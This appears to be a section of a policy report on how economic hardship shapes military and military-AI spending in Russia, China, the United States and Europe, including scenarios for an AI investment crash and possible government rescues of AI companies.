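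Some of the new thinking came from contacts abroad. Soviet scientists had been meeting Western colleagues since the 1950s, and Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* traces how such contacts influenced Soviet policy from Nikita Khrushchev's time. In *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, the American physicist Frank von Hippel (2013) describes three Soviet physicists and a historian who advised Gorbachev and worked with American groups to make their proposals more acceptable in Washington. In 1986 a private American organisation set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site, which showed that Moscow could accept foreign monitoring on Soviet soil. Much of this history comes from people who took part and may overrate what they achieved. Since the contacts continued through decades of heavy military spending, they can't by themselves explain why restraint came in the late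 1980s.

The most popular explanation in the United States is American pressure, with Reagan's build-up and planned missile defence convincing Moscow that it could not win. Gorbachev did fear a new round of competition, and told the Politburo in October 1986 that it would be "beyond our capabilities". But in Richardson's model, a larger American arsenal on its own makes the Soviet Union arm more, and Gorbachev's first plan did increase military spending. Pressure leads to restraint only if the other side already finds the race too expensive. In Rorotoko's *The Human Factor* (2021), the political scientist Archie Brown makes the related objection that Soviet leaders did not give way in the early Cold War, when the United States was far stronger, and that by the 1980s each side could destroy the other.

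The American build-up had also stalled by then, because Congress was trying to reduce the deficit. Soviet leaders were therefore making concessions to a rival whose military spending had stopped rising.

The economic explanation seems to account best for the timing of the cuts, which came soon after Gorbachev's plan failed and continued economies that earlier leaders had begun. It explains much less well how far he went, since a government that only wanted to save money could have reduced its forces slowly and bargained for something in return. Gorbachev went further in 1989, when he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall without sending in troops. Wohlforth attributes this to a reluctance to use force because of the cost, already visible over Poland in 1980–81. But Poland's government had stayed in power then without a Soviet invasion, because the Polish army imposed martial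 law. In 1989 Gorbachev did not press the Eastern European governments to do the same, which looks more like a matter of belief than of money. In the model's terms, the economy raised *a* and Gorbachev lowered *g*.

### Russia's war economy since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves and restricted its imports of chips and machinery. Russia's military spending rose anyway. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that it reached $149 billion in 2024, 38% more than in 2023. That was 7.1% of GDP, compared with roughly 4% in 2021.

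For the first three years of the war, Russia's economy held up much better than many Western officials had expected. Output fell by between 1% and 2% in 2022, then grew by more than 4% in each of the next two years. High energy prices brought in large revenues in 2022, and Russia found new buyers in China and India. Its government debt was below 20% of output when the war began. Orders for shells, vehicles and uniforms, together with large payments to soldiers, then raised incomes across much of the country.

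Part of Russia's arms spending does not appear in the military budget. Craig Kennedy of Harvard University's Davis Center, a former banker, estimated in January 2025 that Russian banks had lent $210 billion to $250 billion to arms makers, largely because the state required it. These loans hide military spending, as Mefo bills did during German rearmament in the 1930s, and leave the banks with the risk.

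The strain became much clearer in 2025. Russia's economic growth fell to about 1% after the central bank raised its interest rate to 21% in October 2024 to control inflation. The federal deficit reached 2.6% of output, about five times the original plan. The government raised value-added tax from 20% to 22% in January 2026, mainly to pay for defence and security.

Russia's 2026 budget shows the first sign of restraint, with about 12.9 trillion roubles for national defence, down from 13.5 trillion in the plan for 2025. With inflation of 6%, that would be a real cut of about a tenth. But the government spent more than it first planned in earlier war years, and the 2026 figure is still more than three times the 3.6 trillion roubles it spent in 2021.

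Russia since 2022 is a clear counterexample to the idea that economic pressure soon forces a state to disarm. It does not show that hardship makes states arm, because the war caused both the spending and the sanctions. Comparison with the Soviet Union suggests that Russia could sustain its military spending for some time. As a share of output, that spending is less than half the Soviet level, and Russia's 2025 deficit was less than a quarter of the Soviet deficit in 1989.

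Sanctions may even have worked against restraint. Defense Priorities' *The imperative of prudent US Russia policy* (2024) argues that sanctions often harden the Russian leadership's position and undermine arms control talks, which would raise *g*. Sanctions can also raise *a* by making money and parts harder to find. Any effect they have on Russian hostility is hard to separate from the effect of the war itself.

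### Drones and military AI under sanctions

Russia has built drones in enormous numbers despite scarcity. President Vladimir Putin said that the armed forces received about 140,000 in 2023 and more than 1.5 million in 2024. Most were small and cheap. A factory in Tatarstan makes the larger Geran, based on Iran's Shahed, which can fly more than 1,000 kilometres and explode on its target. In one night in September 2025, Russia launched about 800 attack drones and decoys at Ukraine. Two months later, it announced that unmanned systems had become a separate branch of its forces.

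Jamming gave both sides a reason to put AI on drones, because a drone that recognises a vehicle from its own camera can finish an attack after the enemy blocks its radio signal. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could find and choose targets by itself. It ran on a small computer made by the American company Nvidia, which Russia is not supposed to be able to buy. Sanctions had evidently made such parts more expensive and their supply less reliable, but each drone needs only one. Russia has also got around jamming without AI, by controlling drones through many kilometres of thin optical fibre.

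Training the most advanced AI models takes tens of thousands of chips and people who know how to use them. Russia's digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 computing specialists, a tenth of the total, had left the country that year. The bank Sberbank and the internet company Yandex have built language models, but Russia remains far behind the United States and China. War and economic strain have pushed Russian military AI towards small programs that do one job on cheap hardware. A military programme of this kind can grow quickly during hard times while adding little to general AI progress.

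### Pifer's argument about arms agreements

Steven Pifer suggested that hardship might make Russia favour disarmament because many of its nuclear missiles and submarines were close to retirement. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and a lower limit would mean building fewer replacements. In *Nuclear Arms Control Opportunities*, written soon after President Barack Obama's re-election in 2012, Pifer and O'Hanlon call the money Russia could save one of the main reasons to expect its interest in a lower limit.

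Such a deal looked attractive because Russia could have kept its equal status at much lower cost. In September 2012, the United States had 806 deployed missiles and bombers and Russia had 491, according to Pifer (2012), in *Nuclear Arms Control*. To reach the existing limit of 700, Russia would have had to add 209 while also replacing its old ones. Under the limit of 500 that Pifer proposed, the United States would have had to remove 306 and Russia none.

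Yet Russia did not take up the idea, for reasons that had little to do with money. It wanted limits on American missile defences and precise non-nuclear weapons, and it saw nuclear weapons as the basis of its superpower status. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported Pifer's view that Russians also took pride in being the country Washington turned to for nuclear talks. That pride would be a reason to negotiate, but not necessarily to give up weapons.

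The next few years were a fair test of the argument. Oil prices collapsed after mid-2014, Western countries imposed their first sanctions over Ukraine, and Russian output fell by about 2% in 2015. In *The Future of U.S.-Russian Arms Control*, Pifer (2016) still thought that pressure on military budgets might create interest in a new treaty, but he found little sign of that interest in Moscow. Meanwhile, Russia was developing a missile that the INF Treaty prohibited. In *Moscow and Washington Are Heading Down a Very Risky Path*, Pifer (2019) names that missile as the main cause of the treaty's collapse.

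SIPRI recorded a real fall of 20% in Russia's military spending in 2017, though a one-off repayment of arms makers' debts had inflated the figure for 2016. A government short of money can cut its military budget without signing an arms control treaty, which leaves it free to reverse the cut later. Russia was far poorer in the 1990s, yet its parliament did not approve the START II treaty, signed in January 1993, until 2000, largely because of disputes over NATO's expansion and American missile defence.

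Savings from nuclear cuts would also be small compared with the cost of the present war. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons put Russian nuclear spending at $8.1 billion in 2024, about 5% of SIPRI's figure for all military spending. Halving nuclear spending would save less than 3% of the total. Russia also has less left to save, because it has already paid for many of the new missiles and submarines that a treaty in 2013 might have made unnecessary. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Still Needs Arms Control*, Russia appears to have little incentive to limit its arsenal after years of modernisation.

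Pifer's argument still has some merit. Devyatkin (2026) recounts that Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to New START's central limits for another year if the United States did the same. Russia's economy was slowing, and the limits would have spared it a race to add warheads while it was paying for a war. But the offer did not restore on-site inspections, which had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and it covered none of the drones, shells and missiles being used in Ukraine. President Donald Trump said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires", and promised a better one that would include other countries. New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

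## US and Chinese military AI spending under debt and slow growth

Neither American debt nor China's slowdown has yet led to a clear reduction in military AI spending. China's defence budget has kept growing by about 7% a year, even as its property market collapsed. The US government requested a huge increase in military AI spending for 2027 while paying record interest on its debt, but Congress seems unlikely to fund most of the increase.

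### The two defence budgets

Countries spent $2,887 billion on their armed forces in 2025, according to SIPRI (2026). After inflation, this was 2.9% more than in 2024 and the eleventh yearly rise in a row.

| | Spending in 2025 ($ billion) | Real change, 2024–25 | Real change, 2016–25 | Military burden, 2016 | Military burden, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 954 | −7.5% | +11% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
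| China | 336 | +7.4% | +62% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Germany | 114 | +24% | +118% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | −2.0% | +32% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| France | 68 | +1.5% | +21% | 1.9% | 2.0% |

American military spending fell mainly because Congress approved no new money for military aid to Ukraine in 2025, and SIPRI counts such aid as spending by the donor. The country's debts had little to do with the fall.

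China's official defence budget for 2025 was 1.78 trillion yuan, or about $249 billion. SIPRI's estimate of China's military spending is about a third higher because it includes items outside that budget, such as the paramilitary police. The official budget for 2026 is 1.91 trillion yuan ($277 billion), according to China Daily's *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026*.

The White House (2026) proposed $1.5 trillion for defence in 2027, up from $1 trillion, and compared the increase to those just before the Second World War. The Pentagon's share is $1.45 trillion, which its *Mandatory Budget Overview* (Department of War, 2026) divides into $1.1 trillion of ordinary annual funding and $350 billion of one-time money. Congress would have to approve the one-time money through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority.

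### Finding the AI in a defence budget

The request includes $58.5 billion for AI and for joint command and control, the systems that pass information and orders between the services. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that $46 billion of this would pay for a "sovereign AI arsenal" over several years. One identifiable part is $4.2 billion for the military's own AI infrastructure, which had no funding in the previous two years and depends entirely on reconciliation, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*. Washington Examiner's *AI and military leaders raise alarm bells on China’s growing dominance* puts the 2025 request for AI research and advanced command and control at $3.2 billion. If the two categories cover the same spending, the request grew 18-fold in two years.

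A further $53.6 billion would go to an initiative called Drone Dominance, though much of it would be spent on neither AI nor drones. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) lists $16.9 billion for buying unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defences against drones, $13.5 billion for supplying troops under attack, $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy" and $4.3 billion for institutions and staff. Only the $4.5 billion is plainly for software that lets machines act together, and people control many of the drones remotely.

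The same money is also easy to count twice. Particle.news' *Pentagon Unveils $1.5 Trillion FY2027 Defense Request* describes funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office, rising from about $226 million to roughly $54 billion. The increase appears to be largely the Drone Dominance money under another name.

The Pentagon doesn't know how much it spends on AI in total. These budget lines exclude secret programmes and the AI inside fighter jets and missiles, which the Pentagon pays for as part of the weapon. They also exclude AI software that commands buy from the same operating accounts they use for fuel and training.

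China does not publish a figure for its military AI spending. Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined Chinese military contracts from 2020 and estimated that the armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, a little under 1% of the official defence budget at the time. Defense One (2023) reported a higher estimate from Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, who told Congress that China's military spent 1% to 2% of its budget on AI, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% for the Pentagon. Scale AI sold AI services to the Pentagon, so it stood to gain if Congress believed him. The Georgetown estimate is better supported, but it covers only contracts that the military made public.

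These figures exclude company spending on general-purpose AI, which is far larger. Epoch AI puts capital expenditure on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. Companies spend it to serve advertisers, programmers and chatbot users, and the military does not decide what the data centres run. If a company builds a data centre for $10 billion and rents $100 million worth of it to the army, the military spending is $100 million, which the defence budget already includes. Counting the other $9.9 billion as military spending would make the United States appear to be militarising rapidly whenever Google built more data centres. Civilian capacity still matters to military strength as a reserve, since a government might take it over in a war.

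### Arms race or contest of adoption?

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks the United States and China are clearly not in an AI arms race. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he defined an arms race as above-normal defence spending driven by competition between two countries. He cited a Bloomberg analysis that put AI at about 1% of the Pentagon's budget. "That's not even a priority", he said, adding that the real priority was the F-35 fighter.

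Scharre argues that the two militaries are competing over adoption. Both can get roughly the same AI, since leading American and Chinese developers are perhaps six to 12 months apart. But he thinks the AI the US military uses is at least five years behind the best available, so a one-year lead in the laboratory matters little. The side that reorganises its units and finds good uses for the technology should gain more than the side with the better model. Scharre told the Senate that this is because most innovation now happens outside the Defense Department, unlike 50 years ago. A January paper from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a Philadelphia think tank, also describes a race to move AI from experiments to trusted use in the field (FPRI 2026).

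Scharre gave his figure in an interview that Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, before the 2027 budget request. That request would give 4% of the Pentagon's budget to AI and joint command and control. If Congress refused the $46 billion AI arsenal, $12.5 billion would remain, or about 1.1% of ordinary funding. Scharre's figure may therefore be roughly right for another year if Congress refuses the arsenal, but it may soon be out of date if Congress funds it.

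His argument about spending is weaker than his argument about adoption. A military can race in AI without spending much, because software is cheap compared with ships, and 1% of the US military budget is over $9 billion. A better test of an arms race is whether each side's spending responds to the other's. Military spending as a share of GDP has fallen in the US since 2016 and stayed the same in China, which doesn't look like a general arms race. Nobody outside China has good enough figures to tell whether there is one in AI alone.

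### China's slump

In August 2020 the Chinese government limited borrowing by property developers. Evergrande, one of the largest, defaulted the following year, and sales of new homes then fell by almost half. Local governments suffered badly because they own the land and had relied on selling it to developers. They had also borrowed heavily through companies set up to build roads and industrial parks. By the end of 2023, this "hidden" debt was officially 14.3 trillion yuan, and the International Monetary Fund's estimates are several times higher. In November 2024 the central government let local governments replace 10 trillion yuan of it with cheaper official bonds.

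| | Economic growth | Land sales (trillion yuan) | Growth in the official defence budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8.1% | 8.7 | 6.8% |
| 2022 | 3.0% | 6.7 | 7.1% |
| 2023 | 5.2% | 5.8 | 7.2% |
| 2024 | 5.0% | 4.9 | 7.2% |
| 2025 | 5.0% | 4.2 | 7.2% |
| 2026 | 4.5–5% (target) | | 7.0% |

The growth and land-sale figures are the official ones as first published. China's economic growth target for 2026 is its lowest in decades (Fatimah, 2026, *China sets lower growth target as domestic consumption lags*). In the same week that it lowered this target, the government also slowed the growth of the defence budget, but only slightly, from 7.2% in each of the previous three years to 7% (RTHK, 2026, *China's defence budget growth slows to 7pc*).

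A Chinese military spokesman quoted by the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) said the government coordinates defence with economic growth. Defence spending did follow the economy in the mid-2010s, when growth slowed and the yearly increase in the defence budget fell from over 10% to between 7% and 8%. It has followed the economy less closely since 2021. The defence budget has grown by 7% a year, while the economy has grown by only 4% to 5% in nominal terms because prices have been flat or falling. Between 2021 and 2024, the government's main budget revenue rose by about 8% in total, and the defence budget rose by 23%.

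This is consistent with SIPRI's finding that China's military spending has stayed at 1.7% of GDP. If the military budget grows by 7% a year and the economy by 4%, a share of 1.65% rises to 1.75% in two years, a change that rounding can easily hide. China can keep increasing its military budget faster than its economy grows for a long time because it started from a low share. In the Soviet Union, by contrast, military spending was already 15% to 20% of output when growth slowed.

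So the slump did not affect the total defence budget. It mostly hurt local governments, many of which cut officials' pay or paid suppliers late, and families whose homes lost value. The central government also protected science spending, raising it by 10% in both 2024 and 2025, faster than the defence budget. This suggests a preference for technology in general rather than a special fear of the United States.

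State money for AI and chips also increased during the slump. A national chip fund set up in May 2024 had 344 billion yuan ($47 billion), about as much as the previous two combined, and an AI fund of 60 billion yuan followed in January 2025. State banks moved lending from property to manufacturing. The slump may even have helped AI, because officials wanted a new source of growth to replace housing. But local governments supplied much of the money for earlier technology funds, and they now have less to invest.

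Trends in military AI purchases are less clear. A later Georgetown study found 2,857 Chinese military contract notices related to AI in 2023 and 2024, many of them for civilian companies and universities. That is a lot of activity, but the count doesn't measure whether spending rose. An anti-corruption campaign that removed senior officers and arms-industry managers also disrupted Chinese procurement. A separate SIPRI survey found that the arms sales of China's largest military companies fell by about 10% in 2024 as contracts were delayed or cancelled. Without knowing about the campaign, a reader could mistake that fall for an effect of the economic slump.

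### Is China short of money or of chips?

Chinese AI developers have much less compute than American ones, mostly because they are short of chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it cost $6.4 billion. In November, Epoch AI calculated that Horinger had about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

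At Horinger's cost per unit of compute, a Chinese centre as large as Colossus 2 would cost about $91 billion. This is a third of China's official defence budget but only about half a percent of the country's yearly output, and builders would spread the cost over several years. A government that can put $47 billion into one chip fund could afford it. Electricity isn't the obstacle either, since Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings* describes Chinese power as cheap and plentiful, while American companies wait years for new capacity.

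The chips themselves are much harder to get. They need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, and export controls restrict China's access to this memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But Nvidia also gets more computing from each gigabyte, and that advantage is set to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. By these estimates, Nvidia's total computing output is about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and will still be about 100 times as large in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory that year, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

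Money alone can't quickly close China's gap with the US in AI chip production, and export licences can matter more than budgets. CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, calculates that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to even half of Nvidia's. It also finds that importing three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

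Money can also affect China's chip supply. China is trying to build its own memory and chip factories, which cost tens of billions of dollars, and a long slump could make the state less willing to cover years of losses. Badly planned spending can also waste scarce chips. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025 that many data centres built in a rush by local governments and their partners stood largely empty, often because their chips or locations didn't meet users' needs.

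The chip shortage probably affects military AI less than the largest civilian models. A drone needs one small chip, and an army that adapts an existing Chinese model doesn't have to train its own. If Scharre is right about adoption, the shortage hurts China's armed forces less than the 7% figure implies.

### American deficits and the 2027 request

The US government's net interest costs rose from $352 billion in 2021 to about $970 billion in 2025, as the Treasury replaced maturing debt at higher rates. The 2025 deficit was about $1.8 trillion, or 6% of output, even though the economy was growing. Interest costs passed defence spending in 2024, and the historian Niall Ferguson thinks that a great power that spends more on interest than on defence risks losing that status. If interest rates rise by one percentage point, the yearly cost of about $30 trillion of debt eventually rises by $300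 billion, around five times the Pentagon's budget request for AI and joint command and control.

Debt briefly restrained the Pentagon's budget. In June 2023, as part of a deal to raise the debt limit, Congress capped national defence spending at $886 billion for 2024 and $895 billion for 2025, a 1% increase that was smaller than inflation. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in each of those years, so its AI request also lost value to inflation, by about as much as the rest of the budget.

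The restraint ended once one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. In July 2025 Congress used reconciliation to pass a law that added about $150 billion for defence. The Congressional Budget Office expected the law to increase deficits by $3.4 trillion over ten years. With its 2027 request, the White House proposed cutting non-defence programmes by about 10%, which would cover only a small part of the increase in defence spending.

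In June, senators responsible for the budget doubted that another reconciliation bill could pass to provide the $350 billion planned for 2027 (Novelly, *‘A terrible risk’*, 2026). By November, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee was saying that the money was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). He thought a smaller bill might still pass to cover the cost of military operations in Venezuela and Iran.

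The Senate Appropriations Committee explained this refusal in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. It wanted steadier growth in defence spending and objected to paying for lasting needs with "one-time infusions of cash". It did not present the national debt as the reason for turning down the larger sum. The committee also complained that defence spending was still too low at 3.22% of output, compared with about 4.5% under the full $1.5 trillion.

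The Senate bill moves nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into ordinary funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for the Pentagon's autonomy office. The F-35 gets $14 billion, more than twice as much, which supports Scharre's remark about the Pentagon's real priority.

The Senate committee added about $92 billion to programmes it favoured, such as munitions and drones, but its total is $25 million below the ordinary request, so roughly the same amount must have come from elsewhere in the budget. Smith (2026) reports in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* that the Pentagon has said it would consider a similar trade-off, cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect low-cost drones if it didn't receive the $350 billion.

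Drones might do well in a tight budget because they are cheap. The Army plans to buy about 340,000 small drones for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. The Senate bill provides $2.4 billion for 15 extra F-35Cs, the version that flies from aircraft carriers, or $160 million each. One F-35C costs about as much as 54,000 drones. Drones can't do the same job as the aircraft, but they give a military facing budget cuts a cheap way to buy at least some firepower. Scharre (2026) sees the low prices as a drawback for the United States, because smaller states and armed groups can afford drones too.

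Funding for AI software has done less well. Lackey (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that the war with Iran, which began in February 2026, drained the operating accounts from which commands buy AI tools. In June the president ordered the whole national security system to adopt AI faster. The same month, the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funds but set nothing aside specifically for AI software. The nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". Lackey discloses working for a company that sells such software to the Pentagon, but the mechanism is believable, since the Navy was also cutting training and flying hours. If the US and China are competing over adoption, a shortage in these accounts may do more harm than the loss of a large procurement programme. An expensive war caused this shortage, though, rather than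 a weak economy.

Spending has also shifted from research to procurement. The 2027 request would cut the Army's science and technology funding from about $4 billion to $2.9 billion. A general shortage of money can't explain that cut, because the Army's total budget would grow by nearly a quarter.

### Europe's choice

European governments rearmed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, even though economic growth was weak. SIPRI estimates that military spending in Europe, including Russia and Ukraine, reached $864 billion in 2025, 14% more than in 2024 and twice as much as in 2016. Germany's economy shrank slightly in both 2023 and 2024, yet its military spending grew by more than 10% in each of those years and by 24% in 2025.

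Many of these governments cut their armed forces during the slump after 2008. This time, they faced a greater threat from Russia and had doubts about American protection. Weak growth seems to have mainly affected how much they spent and how they paid for it. Germany had low debt, so in 2025 it exempted military spending above 1% of output from its constitutional limit on borrowing. Britain, with far more debt, cut foreign aid to help pay for a future increase, and its military spending fell by 2% that year. France, with even higher debt, raised its military spending by only 1.5%.

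Larger defense budgets may also include spending with little military purpose. NATO members agreed in June 2025 to aim to spend 5% of GDP on defense and security by 2035, of which 1.5 percentage points can go to loosely defined security spending. SIPRI mentions Italy's reported attempt to count a bridge to Sicily toward the target.

### Do slowing powers become more aggressive?

Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, argues that China's slowdown makes the country more dangerous. In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), and earlier in *Danger Zone* (2022) with Hal Brands, he studies great powers that grew much faster than the rest of the world, then slowed sharply for years. He argues that the boom gives such a country a strong army and high ambitions, and alarms its neighbours. When growth slows, its companies look for markets and raw materials abroad, and its rulers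 worry about unrest. They suppress dissent, spend more on the armed forces and use force or pressure to try to secure what growth no longer provides.

A country that believes its power has peaked may go to war earlier than one that is still rising, even if both are equally strong today. Suppose a government thinks it has a 50% chance of winning a war now. It has a reason to wait if it expects that chance to rise to 70% in ten years, and a reason to fight sooner if it expects the chance to fall to 30%.

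Beckley's cases include the following, each of which has a complication.

| Country | Slowdown | Expansion | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Depression after 1893 | War with Spain and rule over the Philippines, 1898 | The economy was already recovering |
| Russia | Slump from about 1900 | Occupation of Manchuria and war with Japan, 1904 | The push into Manchuria began in the boom of the 1890s |
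| Japan | Slow 1920s, then the Depression | Conquest of Manchuria, 1931 | Japan accepted limits on its navy during the 1920s |
| France | End of the post-war boom in the 1970s | Military interventions in Africa | France had been intervening there since the 1960s |
| Russia | Crisis of 2008–09, then weak growth | Seizure of Crimea, 2014 | Russia invaded Georgia in August 2008, after years of fast growth |

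Germany before 1914 is another of his examples and perhaps the most disputed. Its leaders did fear that their position would weaken, but mainly because Russia was growing stronger. The German economy was still growing.

Critics also point to slowing powers that became less aggressive. Japan stagnated after 1991, following an exceptional boom, and kept military spending at about 1% of GDP. The Soviet Union gave up Eastern Europe after a long slowdown. Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent (2011) examined 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell behind its rivals, and found that the declining power reduced its commitments in at least 11 of them and perhaps as many as 15. These cases differ somewhat from Beckley's, because a country can fall behind without having boomed first.

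Beckley can reply that Japan in the 1990s was a democracy with American protection and open export markets, so it had little to gain from force. That is reasonable, but it narrows the theory, because slowdowns would then be dangerous mainly in authoritarian countries that fear losing access to trade. China fits that description, and the Soviet Union in the 1980s roughly did too.

Whether China has peaked is also uncertain. Its population has been shrinking since 2022, and its economy, measured in dollars, fell from about three-quarters the size of America's in 2021 to less than two-thirds in 2025. The economist Nicholas Lardy argues that the dollar comparison is misleading, since much of the change came from a weaker yuan and higher American inflation. Official figures show China's economy still growing about twice as fast as America's in real terms. China also leads the world in manufacturing,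 and the AI gap described above comes largely from export controls, which may not last.

Beckley's argument depends on what Chinese leaders believe. In 2021 Xi Jinping told officials that time was on China's side. If he still thinks so, he has a reason to wait, whatever foreign economists conclude about the property market.

The military evidence is mixed. If Beckley's theory is right, a slowing China should spend a rising share of its output on arms, but any rise so far has been too small to show in SIPRI's figures. Chinese military exercises around Taiwan became larger and more complex in 2025, and Taiwan raised its military spending by 14%, its largest increase since at least 1988. But Beckley dates the start of China's slowdown to the late 2000s, when growth began to fall from its peak of about 14% a year. The slowdown therefore covers almost everything China has done in the South China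 Sea and around Taiwan since then, so the dates can't show whether slower growth caused these actions or whether China was using the stronger navy that earlier growth had paid for.

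## How an AI crash or a continued boom would change US–China rivalry

An AI crash would probably hurt the United States more than China at first, because private investors fund most American AI. It would not necessarily ease the rivalry, because American AI companies might turn to the military for money, and a smaller American lead could tempt both countries to take more risks.

### A crash that favours China

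Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes how a crash could weaken the US position against China. In its scenario, American AI companies run short of money, lay off skilled staff and raise prices beyond what many customers can afford. They also pursue defence contracts, because the government is a more reliable customer than the public. Chinese developers, who have favoured smaller and cheaper open-source models, win customers in poorer countries, much as Chinese companies did with mobile phones and solar panels. Once a country has built its public services around a Chinese system, switching is expensive, so the country remains dependent on it. Washington responds with new export controls on advanced chips.

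This scenario rests partly on Chatham House's view that language models were reaching a plateau, but during 2026 they improved faster than before. A crash now seems more likely to come from debt or disappointing sales. In that case, American companies would still have the best models to sell, and some customers would pay extra for them.

The part about money is better supported. Bego reports that American companies received about 75% of the world's venture capital for AI in 2025, and Chinese companies about 5%. China's total AI investment that year was an estimated $98 billion, including about $56 billion from the government. If private investment in China halved and government investment stayed the same, the total would fall by only about a fifth. Chinese AI companies have also continued to gain market share during a steep fall in share prices.

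But China is short of the chips it needs to serve foreign customers. Open models get around this because customers can run them on their own computers, but the developer then earns little. Chinese models could therefore spread widely without bringing in enough money to develop their successors. China might not be the only country to gain from a crash. An opinion article in The Week (2026) argues that a crash would improve India's relative position, because its AI strategy relies on public digital services rather than expensive frontier models.

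The prediction about export controls could easily be wrong. If American companies stopped ordering chips, Nvidia would have a strong reason to lobby for more sales to China. The US government has already agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and it takes a cut of some of the company's sales. A crash could therefore ease China's chip shortage, unless American officials cared more about keeping their lead than about rescuing their chip industry. Tighter controls would also invite retaliation, since China dominates the mining of rare earths, which ORF Middle East's *The Geopolitical Implications of the Looming AI Bubble* describes as essential for making AI chips.

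### Would the military rescue AI companies?

The contracts the Pentagon has signed are far too small to replace private investment. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). The companies have to compete for individual orders, so they may receive less. Even if all four received the full amount, the total of $800 million would be about 0.1% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026. By April 2026, Anthropic was earning $200 million every two and a half days.

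Some larger contracts contain little new money. In July 2026, Oracle won a Pentagon deal worth $7 billion over ten years, but it mostly combines existing software licences. Collins (2026), in *Oracle awarded 10-year $7 billion Pentagon deal to supply Department of War*, reports that the deal should save $441 million.

The military can also switch AI suppliers. After a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other companies by October 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A company that had lost its private investors would be in a weak position in such a dispute, and might agree to military uses of its models that it would otherwise refuse.

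The Pentagon requested $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal" in 2027, about one and a half times what Anthropic raised from investors in February 2026. That much could keep one or two labs running for a while. But it is only about 6% of the four big companies' investment for a single year, and Congress seems unlikely to provide most of the money.

Loan guarantees could go much further, because the government pays nothing when it signs one. Suppose it guaranteed $250 billion of data-centre debt that had a 20% chance of default, and that lenders would lose 40% of their money in a default without the guarantee. The expected cost would be $20 billion, and the builder could borrow the whole $250 billion more cheaply. So far the guarantee under discussion is private. In July 2026 Nvidia was in talks to guarantee that amount of debt for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia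 in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). A chipmaker's guarantee is worth least in an AI crash, when its own sales are collapsing. In November 2025, after OpenAI's finance chief had raised the idea of government backing, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said there would be no federal bailout for AI.

President Trump has since sounded more flexible. In September 2026 he ruled out nationalising the leading labs, but when asked about taking shares in them, as the government had done with the chipmaker Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that". *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) adds that OpenAI had reportedly offered the government 5% of its shares in July, while Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake. Owning shares would give the government a financial reason to keep a company in business, even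 if it had paid nothing for them.

Governments can also help an industry through regulation. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, call this a "covert bailout", a term from the law professor Cheryl Block. Their main example is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, approved by the Senate in November 2026, which would make data centres easier to build. They also cite the financial regulator's August decision to exempt some data-centre debt from important rules, which makes the debt easier to sell on. They acknowledge that the bill contains no explicit bailout. It would help a healthy industry as well as a failing one, and easier permits are of little use to a company that can't afford to build.

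An open rescue would also be unpopular. A poll cited by Trump's interviewers found that 71% of Americans opposed building data centres. *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) urges Democrats to refuse to bail out the industry. A new Democratic majority takes its seats in Congress in January 2027.

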